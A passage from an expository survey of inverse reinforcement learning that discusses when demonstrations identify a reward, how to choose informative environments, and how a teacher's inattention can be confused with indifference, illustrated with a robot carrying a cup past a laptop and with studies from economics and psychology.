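For weighted features, their theorem requires that the features be linearly independent and that the enlarged matrix pass its own rank test. Identifying the reward up to a constant may not identify the weights. For example, the proximity features for the laptop and an owner who always sits directly behind it are linearly independent, and the reward can be identifiable up to a constant, even though demonstrations determine only the sum of the two weights. Recovering the weights themselves requires the stronger version of the test, in which no combination of features is constant and the matrix has full rank.

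A robot may not need the exact reward to act optimally in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with two experts gives optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. In their windy grid, the recovered reward was wrong, as the theory predicts, but after four experts had acted under different wind patterns, it still produced the right behaviour under a new pattern. By the same reasoning, an undetermined θ_laptop does no harm in a new kitchen where the laptop is again out of reach.

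### What one environment can settle

Both sets of results assume that we know the person's behaviour in every state. If the cup never comes near the laptop, we don't know how the person would act if it did. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) uses only states that the demonstrator can reach, and it needs only one environment, provided that the task ends after a known number of steps. A deadline partly replaces a second discount because the person's last choice reflects only immediate reward, while earlier choices also reflect what follows.

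Shehab and colleagues calculate the set of all changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged. If this set contains only constants, the reward is identifiable up to a constant. The check is practical to compute. The reward is identifiable in this sense on an open 5-by-5 grid with a horizon of 15 steps, but not if the agent can no longer stay where it is. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every move then changes colour, so a bonus on black cells arrives every second step whatever the agent does. The reward is also not identifiable on two grids with barriers. In one, the agent starts inside a strip that it can leave but not re-enter. In the other, a wall forces it up the left-hand column. In both grids, the reward in those cells can change without affecting behaviour.

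The researchers then assumed that reward in the walled grid depends only on the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. All four placements they report for these landmarks passed, and three gave exact weights. The fourth left a constant free because the landmarks were in opposite corners, which makes the two distances add up to 8 in every cell.

The features help because distance changes everywhere on the grid, so moves in the open part also carry information about the walled part. If the teacher's concern about the laptop rises steadily as the cup approaches, choices made a metre away can reveal θ_laptop. But if the teacher cares only about the last 20 centimetres, those choices are uninformative, and a program that assumes a steady rise will draw the wrong conclusion from them.

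Assuming that the reward is simple can further narrow the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider rewards that can change during a task, which allows even more rewards to fit. One of their methods looks for the reward with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end of the task and extends each stretch of constant reward as far as the behaviour allows. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. In a 50-step task with five changes, the method found all five from 8 million trajectories, but only about one from 200,000.

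Their other method looks for the smallest number of features that can explain the behaviour, without a starting list of features. It places the rewards at successive times side by side in a matrix and seeks a matrix of low rank. In a grid with new walls, the recovered reward predicted the demonstrator's behaviour almost as well as the true reward, with a log-likelihood of −1.252 compared with −1.250. A maximum-entropy fit with a fixed reward reached −1.324.

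However, a preference for simple explanations can do harm in the cup task. If the laptop was out of reach in every demonstration, the simplest reward that fits gives the laptop zero weight. The method then returns a single answer, but only because it prefers simplicity. The demonstrations support any other weight on the laptop equally well.

Another test applies to a single recorded movement, or even to part of one. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, assume that no slight variation of the movement would be better. A small change in the controls at any moment therefore brings no first-order improvement. This condition gives linear equations in the feature weights and in some extra unknowns, which represent the effect of the unrecorded part of the movement. The coefficients of these equations form the *recovery matrix*.

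With r features and n numbers describing the arm's state, the weights are determined up to scale once the matrix has rank r + n − 1. If the rank reaches r + n, no nonzero weights satisfy the equations, so the list of features is missing something. Each new moment of recording adds rows to the matrix and, under a mild condition on the dynamics, never lowers its rank. A program can therefore stop recording once the rank reaches r + n − 1.

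In an example with two state variables, one control and three features, the required rank is 4, so at least four steps are needed. In practice, Jin and colleagues' method needed about 20 steps of a 100-step run, wherever the recording began. Older methods, which did not account for the steps after the recording ended, needed 25 steps if the recording began at the first step and about 60 if it began at the third. A computed rank is unreliable with noisy data, so the researchers instead check that the ratio of the matrix's two smallest singular values exceeds a threshold.

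Suppose the laptop feature counts only when the cup is within 30 centimetres of the laptop, and the recorded path stays outside that range. The laptop's column in the recovery matrix is then all zeros, so the rank stays too low to recover the weights, however long the recording. This holds even if the person avoided the laptop on purpose, because the test compares the path only with slight variations of it, none of which enters the range. The Boltzmann model, by contrast, can count steady avoidance as evidence.

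### Choosing the next environment

These tests show whether a set of environments is sufficient. Villin and colleagues ask which environment to use next, given that a demonstration takes a person's time and rearranging the scene is often easy.

Each environment has an *identifiable subspace*, the set of directions along which its demonstrations can determine the weights. This subspace is perpendicular to the kernel of the Hessian and contains every direction that is. Combining demonstrations from several environments adds their Hessians and their identifiable subspaces, so the combined data determine the weights along any linear combination of directions from the separate subspaces.

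A scene can therefore help determine a weight that it cannot determine alone. In one scene, the owner sits behind the laptop, and the demonstrations determine only the sum θ_laptop + θ_owner. In another, the laptop is out of reach and the owner sits beside the cup's path, so the demonstrations determine only θ_owner. Subtracting θ_owner from the sum gives θ_laptop. For example, if the sum and θ_owner are both −2, θ_laptop is 0.

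The method of Villin and colleagues has four steps:

1. The program computes the identifiable subspace of each scene on the list from simulated random movements.
2. During a warm-up, it requests demonstrations in each scene in turn and forms a rough estimate of the weights. It needs this because the information in a choice depends on the weights.
3. It calculates the *information gain* of every scene, as defined below.
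4. It requests a demonstration in the scene with the greatest gain, updates the estimate and returns to step 3.

Let H be the information collected so far and H_P the information that one demonstration in scene P would add. The gain is the largest value of

(vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H v)

over all directions v that the listed scenes can determine. A scene therefore has a high gain if it is informative where the program still knows little.

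Suppose the list has ten scenes. In nine of them, the laptop is at various spots along the far edge, and the demonstrations give information only about how upright the person keeps the cup. In the tenth, the laptop is in the middle of the table, and each demonstration adds 0.105 to the information about θ_laptop, for a weight of −2 and two routes one unit apart. If the program takes the scenes in turn, 10 of 100 demonstrations come from the tenth scene, and the standard error of θ_laptop is about 0.98. Under the greedy rule, the gain for the nine similar scenes is 1 divided by their total number of demonstrations, and the gain for the tenth is 1 divided by its own number. After the warm-up, the program therefore moves towards an even split between the nine similar scenes as a group and the tenth. Fifty demonstrations from the tenth scene reduce the standard error to about 0.44. Taking the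 scenes in turn would require 500 demonstrations to reach that.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the reward a robot loses in any scene is at most that scene's information gain multiplied by a term for the remaining uncertainty, which is the same for all scenes. The greedy rule therefore goes where the guarantee is weakest. With N demonstrations in total, the worst loss across the list is, up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

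d_* d_U / N,

where d_U is the number of directions that the scenes can determine together and d_* is an effective dimension, which also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The number of scenes affects only the length of the warm-up. Their corresponding guarantee for taking scenes in turn has the number of scenes in place of d_U, so with four features and 100 scenes it is 25 times weaker.

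For a scene outside the list, the bound also includes the term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term is proportional to g_⊥B², where g_⊥ measures how much the new scene depends on the undetermined directions and B is the largest size the weights could have. If the laptop was never within reach and we know little about how much the teacher might mind a spill, B is large and the guarantee is very weak, and only a better list of scenes can strengthen it.

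The researchers tested the method on randomly generated decision problems with 20 states and on mazes with 49 cells. The demonstrator in both was a program that followed the Boltzmann model. The maze task had 100 layouts, and the greedy rule needed 20 demonstrations to match the result that taking layouts in turn reached with 100, which is the reported saving of up to five times. This version of the greedy rule skips the warm-up, and the theorem does not cover it. The version with a warm-up used a third of its budget on it and caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

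On the random problems, the benefit of the greedy rule depended on the list of environments. When all ten gave the same information, choosing among them made no difference. When they were all about equally different, the rule took them nearly in turn. Its advantage was greatest when some were near-duplicates and others were unusual. After 100 demonstrations from such a list, the greedy rule's worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.126 without the warm-up and 0.136 with it, compared with 0.196 for taking the environments in turn and 0.244 for staying in one. With equally different environments, both versions of the greedy rule and taking them in turn gave about 0.03, while staying in one gave 0.18, so most of the improvement came from using more than one environment.

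The rule often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. An agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same.

### Moving the laptop into reach

The simplest way to apply this to the cup task is to move the laptop from the far edge of the table to the middle. Before the move, no number of demonstrations could determine the laptop's weight in the reward. After it, about 38 are needed if the true weight is −2 and the two routes are one unit apart. A person can also rearrange the scene to express what they want, but here the program chooses the layout and the person only carries the cup.

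The laptop's exact position matters. If it fills the only gap between two shelves, every route passes over it, and the demonstrations provide no more information about the weight on distance from the laptop than they did when it was at the edge. In the best layout, the wide route requires just enough extra tilt that the person takes each route half the time. Sixteen demonstrations are then enough, provided that other scenes have already determined the weight on tilt.

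However, all the methods in this section assume that the demonstrator responds to every feature they value, which means fixing the attention coefficient β_laptop at 1. A teacher who watches only the rim of the cup behaves as if indifferent to the laptop wherever it stands, even if its true weight is −2. More demonstrations then only tighten the estimate around a weight near zero, with the standard error falling from 0.5 after 16 demonstrations to 0.25 after 64. The rank tests of Rolland and colleagues and of Shehab and colleagues would not reveal the problem, because they examine the environment and the features, which are not at fault here.

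Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to demonstrators who do not act optimally, with an added error proportional to the reward the demonstrator loses. If a teacher cares about keeping coffee off the keyboard but isn't looking at it, that loss can be large, and further demonstrations do not reduce it. New layouts can therefore add missing variation, but they do not make the teacher notice the laptop. Placing the laptop where choices are most informative even makes the learner more confident in the wrong weight, because each careless pass is then stronger evidence for a weight of zero.

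## Does a low-priority feature look different from an unattended one?

The methods so far fix every attention coefficient β_i at 1. Merker and colleagues let the coefficients differ between features, so the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(τ) = exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(τ)) / Z(β, θ).

The coefficients can't be negative, and if β_i = 0, feature i drops out of the formula.

### Behaviour depends only on the product

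The formula contains the attention β_i and the weight θ_i only as the product β_i θ_i. If two people have the same product for every feature, they produce every trajectory with the same probability, so we cannot tell them apart with any amount of data. The product is zero if either β_i or θ_i is zero, and a small weight with full attention can give the same product as a large weight with very little attention, since −0.2 × 1 = −4 × 0.05.

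If the person's attention β stays the same, moving the laptop doesn't help separate it from the weight θ, because behaviour in the new scene still depends on the two only through their product. If the product is −0.2, the identified set is the curve βθ = −0.2. If the product is zero, the set is two crossing lines, θ = 0 with any attention and β = 0 with any weight.

In this model, inattention can only shrink the product toward zero, so a nonzero product shows that the teacher has a preference and sets a minimum for its strength. If β is 1 at full attention and never higher, a product of −0.2 implies that θ is −0.2 or lower, so the teacher minds the laptop at least that much. We can't similarly bound how the teacher would trade laptop distance against tilt, because they may be neglecting the tilt as well.

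Economists have long known a milder form of this problem. The logit model has a scale parameter that multiplies all the coefficients. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that choice data identify only the products of scale and coefficient, so researchers commonly set the scale to 1. The choice of scale does not affect the ratios between coefficients. A tired teacher who becomes equally careless about everything still trades tilt against laptop distance at the same rate. But if attention differs between features, the ratios are unreliable too.

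Fitting a richer model does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose examine attempts to separate differences in scale between people from differences in taste. Models with a separate random scale often fit better, but Hess and Rose argue that the improvement comes from more flexible distributions and that scale and taste remain confounded. Similarly, adding attention coefficients to an IRL model may improve its fit without measuring attention.

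Whether a person gives a feature low priority or doesn't attend to it can matter a great deal to them, even though their behaviour is the same. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) gives an example from consumer choice, where the same choice probabilities fit both a model in which shoppers differ in their preferences and one in which they differ in their attention. The two models lead to very different conclusions about how price changes affect shoppers' welfare.

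The equivalence holds in this model but not in some other models of attention. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), an observer can vary both the options and their attributes. When a person can take or turn down a single option with a single attribute, the probability of taking it equals the probability of attending to the attribute. Adding another option then reveals which of the two the person ranks higher. The cup task doesn't allow the first step, because the robot arm has to take some route. Attention can also be detected if it changes how the person plans, which the formula above rules out.

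### Two teachers and a reminder

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between two routes that are alike except that one passes one unit closer to the laptop. Ana barely minds about the laptop but gives it her full attention, so θ = −0.2 and β = 1. Ben minds a lot but hardly thinks about it, so θ = −4 and β = 0.05. Both take the far route with probability

1 / (1 + e^−0.2) = 0.55.

It is hard even to tell that Ana and Ben aren't indifferent, since an indifferent person takes the far route 50% of the time. We would need roughly 780 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm, based on a formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute. Those choices would still not distinguish Ana from Ben.

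Now somebody reminds both of them about the laptop. Ana was already paying attention, so she still takes the far route 55% of the time. Ben's β rises to 1, which changes his product from −0.2 to −4, and he takes the far route 98% of the time. Ten choices are now usually enough to tell them apart, because Ben takes the far route all ten times with probability 83%, and Ana does so with probability 0.25%.

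| | Weight θ | Attention before | Far route before | Attention after | Far route after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent person | 0 | any | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Ana | −0.2 | 1 | 55% | 1 | 55% |
| Ben | −4 | 0.05 | 55% | 1 | 98% |

Even with the reminder, it still takes about 780 choices to distinguish Ana from the indifferent person. But if the robot's other options differ by several units of reward, confusing a weight of −0.2 with zero does little harm, while confusing either with −4 could lead to the loss of a laptop.

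The log-odds of the far route equal −βθ, so Ben's log-odds rise from 0.2 to 4. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of his attention before the reminder to his attention after it, 0.05, without our knowing his weight. To find the weight, we also need to know how much attention he pays after the reminder. If he instead took the far route 88% of the time after the reminder, his log-odds would be 2, and he could have a weight of −2 with full attention or a weight of −4 with half.

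A reminder would be useful even if we already knew how little attention Ben paid. The information each choice provides about θ is proportional to β². Estimating his weight with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 6,500 choices at β = 0.05 and about 230 at β = 1.

### What we can see without a reminder

Ana's behaviour is hard to distinguish from indifference partly because she is so inconsistent. Merker and colleagues use far more consistent demonstrators in some of their simulations, with β = 50 for each feature the demonstrator attends to. If we take 50 as full attention from here on, Ana's coefficient for the laptop becomes 50, while Ben's, still one twentieth of full attention, becomes 2.5. Both also attend fully to tilt, which has a weight of −1.

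In a *tie*, the routes differ only in proximity to the laptop. Ana's product is now 50 × −0.2 = −10, so she takes the far route 99.995% of the time. Someone with β_laptop = 0 takes it half the time. A few ties are therefore enough to distinguish a low-priority feature from a wholly unattended one.

In a *conflict*, keeping away from the laptop makes the route worse in some other way. Suppose the far route requires one extra unit of tilt. For Ana, the extra tilt lowers the exponent by 50, while passing close to the laptop lowers it by only 10. She takes the close route almost every time, and so does the person who ignores the laptop. A program given only conflicts like this could not distinguish the two people.

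A milder conflict works better than either. If the far route requires only 0.1 units of extra tilt, Ana takes it 99.3% of the time, because the tilt lowers her reward by 5 and the close pass would lower it by 10. The person who ignores the laptop considers only the tilt and takes the far route 0.7% of the time. Seeing the far route chosen once therefore multiplies the odds in favour of attention by 148, compared with only 2 in a tie. However, setting up this test requires a rough idea of how much tilt the person would accept.

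None of this helps with Ben. His product is 2.5 × −4 = −10, the same as Ana's, so he takes the far route in ties and gives it up in conflicts exactly as often as she does. If we vary the extra tilt to find where each of them switches, we get 0.2 units for both. That number is the ratio of the products,

(β_laptop θ_laptop) / (β_tilt θ_tilt) = 10 / 50 = 0.2,

and it equals the ratio of the weights only if the person attends to both features equally. With full attention, Ben would accept up to 4 units of tilt. Partial attention therefore brings back the confusion that a wholly unattended feature avoids, and perfectly consistent behaviour doesn't remove it.

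Ben would be easier to recognise if his attention varied between runs. Suppose he gives the laptop his full attention on one run in ten and ignores it on the rest. In ties, he takes the far route 55% of the time, because he always takes it when he remembers the laptop and takes it half the time when he doesn't. In conflicts where the far route adds one unit of tilt, he takes it 10% of the time, because whenever he remembers the laptop he thinks the far route is well worth the extra tilt. No constant product gives both rates. One that gives 55% in ties makes the far route practically impossible in conflicts, while one that gives 10% in conflicts makes it practically certain in ties.

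These rates could also arise if the person barely cares about the laptop and sometimes forgets the tilt. Choices between routes that differ only in tilt would settle this. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that they treat attention as fixed throughout a session, although it may fluctuate even within a single movement.

### Which test separates which cases

The table gives the chance of taking the far route in each test, where full attention is 50. The conflict adds one unit of tilt, and the reminder raises attention to the laptop to 50 without affecting attention to tilt. In the last column, somebody moves the laptop without mentioning it.

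| Case | Tie | Conflict | Tie after reminder | Conflict after reminder | New scene, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (θ = 0) | 50% | about 0% | 50% | about 0% | same pattern |
| Low-priority (θ = −0.2, β = 50) | about 100% | about 0% | about 100% | about 0% | same pattern |
| Partly attended (θ = −4, β = 2.5) | about 100% | about 0% | about 100% | about 100% | same pattern |
| Unattended (θ = −4, β = 0) | 50% | about 0% | about 100% | about 100% | same pattern |
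| Unexercised (θ unknown) | no such choice | no such choice | no such choice | no such choice | ties and conflicts become possible |

Before the reminder, an indifferent person behaves exactly like an inattentive one, and someone who gives the feature low priority behaves like someone who partly attends to it. A tie after the reminder separates indifference from inattention but not low priority from partial attention, because people this consistent already take the far route in almost every tie. Separating those two requires a conflict after the reminder, in which Ana, who gives the feature low priority, still gives up the far route and Ben, who was partly attending, no longer does.

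A person may also overlook a feature that they would treat as a low priority if they thought of it. With θ = −0.2 and β = 0, the reminder changes their behaviour in ties but not in conflicts. So if somebody starts avoiding the laptop after a reminder, we know they had been overlooking it, but not whether it matters much to them.

A reminder can't help with an unexercised feature, because a teacher who remembers the laptop still has no route that avoids it. We first have to move the laptop so that one route does. If the teacher then takes either route equally often, we also need a reminder to tell whether the laptop is a low priority or the teacher wasn't attending to it.

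### Reminder tests on people

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) reviews a large set of experiments with the same logic. People often share false headlines that they could recognise as false if they thought about it. They may not care about accuracy, or they may care but not think of it while scrolling. The model behind these experiments multiplies each preference by an attention term, as in the cup task, but here attention in any one decision is either 0 or 1.

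In a typical experiment, participants judge the accuracy of a politically neutral headline, then say which other headlines they would share. Across 20 experiments with 26,863 American participants, prompts like this increased sharing discernment, the extent to which people share more true content than false, by 72%. The prompts should have made little difference if participants were knowingly sharing falsehoods. When researchers fitted the model to such data, they found that the average participant disliked sharing false news at least as much as they liked sharing news that suited their politics, but often did not pay attention to accuracy.

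The meta-analysis covers every such experiment the research group ran on American samples between 2017 and 2020, so selective publication can't explain the result. The result comes from one group, though, and the 72% is an average. We can infer from it that inattention was common among participants, but not whether any particular person who shared a false headline had overlooked the problem or didn't care.

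In those experiments, nobody knew the participants' true preferences. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, avoided this problem by using money to set them. He had 590 people choose 80 times between two options. One offered a sum of money and a lottery ticket. The other offered three kinds of coins and three coloured boxes, each worth a known amount. Ten cents is worth the same in any form, so a participant who attended to everything would give it the same weight in every attribute.

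Participants instead responded 113% more strongly to the coins than to the boxes. The gap was still 92% among the 74% of participants who correctly answered every question about what the coins and boxes were worth, so ignorance doesn't explain it. Someone inferring preferences from the choices alone would have concluded that people value money less when it is shown as a coloured box.

Conlon then showed some participants a reminder of what one attribute was worth, which increased their response to that attribute by 69%. An extra ten cents raised the chance of choosing the option by 7.4 percentage points without the reminder and 12.5 with it. The increase was similar among people who already knew the values, so the reminder worked mainly by directing attention. It also raised the overall chance of choosing the option by 2.2 points, even though the reminder was no more likely to appear when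 the attribute was valuable. Conlon infers from this that people leave out an overlooked attribute instead of assuming an average value for it, which supports treating β = 0 as if the feature did not exist.

### What the reminder test assumes

Merker and colleagues describe naming a feature to the teacher as a "causal intervention". Naming the feature can separate attention from preference only if it affects one and not the other. Economists typically make a similar assumption when they use non-experimental data. According to *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025), a study of why families don't claim a food benefit, most models of inattention rely on some variables that affect only attention and others that affect only choice. The study's method doesn't need a variable that affects only attention, but it requires assuming that utility is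 linear and comparing sequences of decisions.

A reminder can easily break this assumption by telling the teacher something new. "Mind the laptop" directs attention, while "mind the laptop, it has the only copy of my thesis on it" also changes how bad the teacher believes a spill would be. In Conlon's model, the response to an attribute is the product of preference, belief and attention, so a change in belief can look like a change in preference or attention.

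His lottery shows how misleading this can be. Participants thought on average that they had a 27% chance of winning, when the true chance was about 10%. Telling them the true odds should have made the lottery less attractive, but it raised demand for the option that included it by 5.1 percentage points. A message that mentioned the lottery without the odds raised demand by 9.1 points. Learning the odds did reduce demand, but being reminded of the lottery increased it by more. Someone who treated the message purely as information would have wrongly concluded that people prefer worse odds.

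The prompt might also change people's preferences. Pennycook and Rand report that researchers checked for this by asking participants after the experiment how important it was to them to share only accurate news. The prompt had no significant effect on the answers. That is reassuring, although people may say accuracy is important whether or not they act on it.

### Caring and complying

A teacher who doesn't care about the laptop may still steer around it after a reminder, because they assume that whoever mentioned it wants them to. The test result would then be mistaken for evidence that the teacher had a preference about the laptop but had neglected it.

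One safeguard is to make sure the reminder gives no information about what anybody wants. Conlon told participants that a computer picked the reminders at random and that the attribute in a reminder was no more likely to be important than the others. Participants had to answer a question about this correctly before continuing. Another safeguard is to test people who don't know they are in an experiment. Pennycook and Rand describe a study on Twitter in which users who had shared articles from two highly partisan sites received a private message asking them to rate one neutral headline. Over the next 24 hours, they shared news from more trustworthy sources.

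We could also test a reminder that shouldn't change behavior. In the headline experiments, asking participants how funny a headline was did not improve what they shared afterwards. For the cup task, we could remind the teacher of an apple on the table. If they start steering around the apple too, they are probably doing what they think is expected of them.

The robot study by Merker and colleagues can't settle this point, because they told all the participants at the start to keep the mug away from electronics. They wanted to test how well different requests direct attention, so they needed everybody to have the same goals. As a result, we don't know how someone indifferent to the laptop would have responded.

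The results also show that people can attend to a feature without agreeing on what to do about it. When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, some participants moved the arm as far away from it as possible. Others tried to demonstrate a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. The average distance barely changed, although most participants reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named. A program that used only the average would not detect the reminder's effect.

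### How much attention the reminder produces

If Ben's behaviour doesn't change after a reminder, he may have been paying full attention all along, or he may not have taken the reminder in. To rule out the second explanation, we need separate evidence that the reminder worked, such as his own account afterwards of what he was concentrating on.

Reminders also take attention away from other things. In Conlon's experiment, the response to the other attributes fell by about 10%. Each drop was small, but together they added up to 75% of the gain for the attribute in the reminder. In the robot study, when the robot asked about the laptop, the variation among participants in how upright they held the cup was about twice what it was without guidance.

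A reminder can make a low priority look like a high one. When laptop distance and tilt conflict, Ana gives up laptop distance because the penalty is 50 for one unit of tilt and only 10 for the close pass. If the reminder makes her concentrate on the laptop so much that she gives tilt a weight of 5 instead of 50, she takes the far route 99.3% of the time. A 10% fall in that weight would not change her choice, but a fall of more than 80% would. Asking the teacher to keep the laptop in mind along with everything else is therefore safer than asking them to focus on it.

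Outside cues may also distort choices by pushing some options out of the person's mind. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out that someone may then choose the option a cue promotes without preferring it to the ones the cue displaced. If the robot suggests a route around the laptop, for example, the teacher may take it without considering a better one.

Putting a number on the weight is still difficult. Suppose the true weights are −2 for laptop proximity and −1 for tilt, so the laptop matters twice as much. Suppose also that full attention is again 1, and that a reminder raises attention to the feature it names to 0.8 and leaves the other at 0.5. After a reminder about the laptop, the products of weight and attention are −1.6 for the laptop and −0.5 for tilt, so the laptop seems to matter 3.2 times as much as tilt. After a reminder about tilt, the products are −1.0 and −0.8,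 and the laptop seems to matter only 1.25 times as much.

Conlon found errors of this kind in his data. A ten-cent box should count as much as a ten-cent coin, but it appeared to count for 31% as much when the reminders were about coins and 147% as much when they were about boxes. He corrects for this by running both experiments and comparing the attributes' responses, each measured under its own reminder. In the cup example, that means dividing −1.6 by −0.8, which gives the correct ratio of 2. In his experiment, the estimate came within 11% of the truth.

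The method works only if both reminders produce the same level of attention. Conlon could check this because he had set the values himself, and he had designed the coins and boxes to be as similar as possible. Distance to a laptop and the tilt of a cup are much less alike, and nobody knows a teacher's true weights in advance. Merker and colleagues tune the attention levels that apply before and after an explanation on simulated people. In their follow-up, where the robot asks people to compare pairs of trajectories, they assume that an explanation sets attention to a fixed level for the features it names and to zero for all others. If a real person gives the laptop only half as much attention as assumed, the program will estimate half the true weight, however many questions it asks.

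## Can behaviour across several tasks separate attention from preference?

So far, we have treated attention as a fixed number that multiplies a weight, so behaviour reveals only the product β_i θ_i. But people concentrate harder on some tasks than on others, often for good reason. If we can predict from the task what a person will attend to, comparing their behaviour across tasks may reveal more about attention and preference than the product alone.

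### Planning with a simplified picture

People often leave things out of a plan deliberately, according to Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. In their theory, *value-guided construal*, a person first forms a *construal*, a simplified picture of the task that includes some objects and omits others. They plan as if the picture were complete, then carry out the plan in the real world, where the omitted objects can still get in the way. The value of a construal c is

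VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U(π_c) is the reward that plan actually earns, and |c| is the number of items in the picture, which stands for mental effort.

Suppose a detour round the laptop reduces the teacher's reward by 0.5, the straight path over it reduces reward by 3 on average because of possible spills, and the effort of thinking about the laptop reduces it by 1. Ignoring the laptop then gives −3 and considering it gives −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so the teacher should consider it. If the straight path reduces reward by only 1.2, the teacher should ignore the laptop (−1.2 against −1.5), even though they would take the detour if thinking about it took no effort.

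In this theory, attention depends on the scene. Moving the laptop onto the direct path makes ignoring it worse for a teacher who cares about it, so that teacher is more likely to take it into account, even without a reminder. In the product model, moving the laptop has no effect on attention.

Ho and colleagues tested the theory on 161 people who steered a dot through twelve mazes. Each maze had seven obstacles in plain view, and participants later rated how aware they had been of each one. The theory predicted these ratings, and in further experiments it predicted which obstacles people could recall. Its predictions still helped explain recall after the researchers accounted for the memories of people who had only looked at the mazes or only moved through them. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, and the theory predicted which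 ones people uncovered and for how long.

These experiments measured attention through memory and mouse movements, not through the routes people took. They also don't show how people find a good construal. A teacher can't work out what would be lost by ignoring the laptop without first thinking about it, so the theory fits somebody who glances at the laptop and dismisses it better than somebody who never notices it.

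### Inferring attention from driving

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, work backwards from a person's behaviour to what they tend to overlook. They add a bias λ_j for each type of object, so the probability of a construal C is proportional to

exp(VOR(C) + Σ_j λ_j n_j(C)),

where n_j(C) is the number of objects of type j in the picture. A negative λ_j means that the person overlooks such objects more than the task justifies. The program can't observe the construal. It therefore calculates how likely the recorded route is under every possible construal, weights the results by the probabilities above, and looks for the biases that make the recorded routes most likely.

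The first test uses a small grid called DrivingWorld. A simulated driver earns 100 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the run. Ice has no penalty of its own, but the car slips sideways on it with probability 0.4. In one layout with two ice patches, a driver with unlimited attention avoids both. A driver with λ_ice = −10 crosses the first patch and avoids the second, while one with λ_ice = −100 crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

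The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 and recorded five routes per driver in each of 25 layouts. The program recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but it was much less accurate for parked cars, the objects that can do the most harm if overlooked.

A rough calculation shows why. If ignoring one object would cost the driver L units of reward, the driver includes it with probability

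1 / (1 + e^−(L − 1 + λ)).

The bias λ affects behaviour only if an object matters enough to alter the route but not so much that every driver attends to it. A driver with λ = −20 almost always ignores a cone with L = 10, while a driver with λ = 0 almost always includes it, so their routes differ. But drivers with λ = −50 and λ = 50 both include a parked car with L = 100 practically every time. A parked car far from the route is also uninformative, because ignoring it doesn't change the route.

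Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice. They generated 100 routes with λ_ice = −10 and gave the IRL program the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. The program could add a bonus for driving on ice, or on ice between cones, and adjust the discount and the amount of randomness. Its best imitation was noisier than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver used two ice patches between cones about equally often, but the imitation used the first and largely avoided the second. The IRL program assumes the driver knows ice is slippery, so it can explain driving on ice only as a taste for ice or as noise.

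Inattention can therefore produce behaviour that a simple reward cannot reproduce. Cao and colleagues' result implies that some fully flexible reward always fits the action probabilities in a single environment, but even that reward would miss how a driver's choices are linked within a run. A driver who leaves an ice patch out of their mental picture of the road ignores it for the whole run, whereas a Boltzmann driver makes a fresh random choice at every step.

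For the second test, the researchers chose ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion dataset of real driving in which the car had to merge, yield or change lanes. To simulate limited attention, they hid all but one of the other vehicles from a trained driving program. Three biases determined which vehicle stayed visible, based on its direction from the car, its heading, and whether it was approaching. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different biases and recorded 80 nine-second runs for each. The program recovered each driver's biases reliably from these twelve minutes of driving, and its estimates needed about that much data to settle.

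The drivers under study were all simulated, although the surrounding traffic followed recorded human driving. Each simulated driver kept one construal for a whole run, so it never started attending to anything new partway through. In both tests, the program that estimated the biases was given the reward. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring reward and attention together to future work.

In the cup task, the reward is what we want to find. If the teacher rarely avoids the laptop, they may be biased against noticing it, or they may care so little about it that taking it into account isn't worth the effort. The runs where they do avoid it could help, because there they act on its full weight. For example, we could see how much tilt they accept to keep the cup away from the laptop. But if such runs are rare, we would need many demonstrations to collect enough of them.

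### Looking harder when the stakes are higher

In the related economic theory of *rational inattention*, information is costly, and people acquire only as much as a decision justifies. Rawat and Rust describe the corresponding IRL problem as testing whether some combination of reward and attention cost fits a person's choices. If raising the stakes makes the person more attentive, their behaviour should change by more than the stakes alone would explain.

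Ana (θ = −0.2, β = 1) and Ben (θ = −4, β = 0.05) both take the far route 55% of the time. Suppose we replace the laptop with a stack of five, and that this makes a close pass five times as bad for both. If their attention stays the same, the log-odds of the far route rise from 0.2 to 1 for both, and both take it 73% of the time.

But Ben may decide that five laptops deserve more care. With one laptop, full attention would raise his chance of taking the far route from 55% to 98%, which increases his expected reward by 4 × 0.43 = 1.7 units. With five, it would raise the chance from 73% to almost 100% and increase his expected reward by 20 × 0.27 = 5.4 units. If the effort of full attention is equivalent to losing 3 units of reward, he makes that effort only when there are five laptops. He then takes the far route almost every time, while Ana has only a 4% chance of taking it ten times in a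 row.

| Person | Far route, one laptop | Far route, five laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, if five laptops are 5 times as bad | 55% | 73% |
| Ben, if his attention stays at 0.05 | 55% | 73% |
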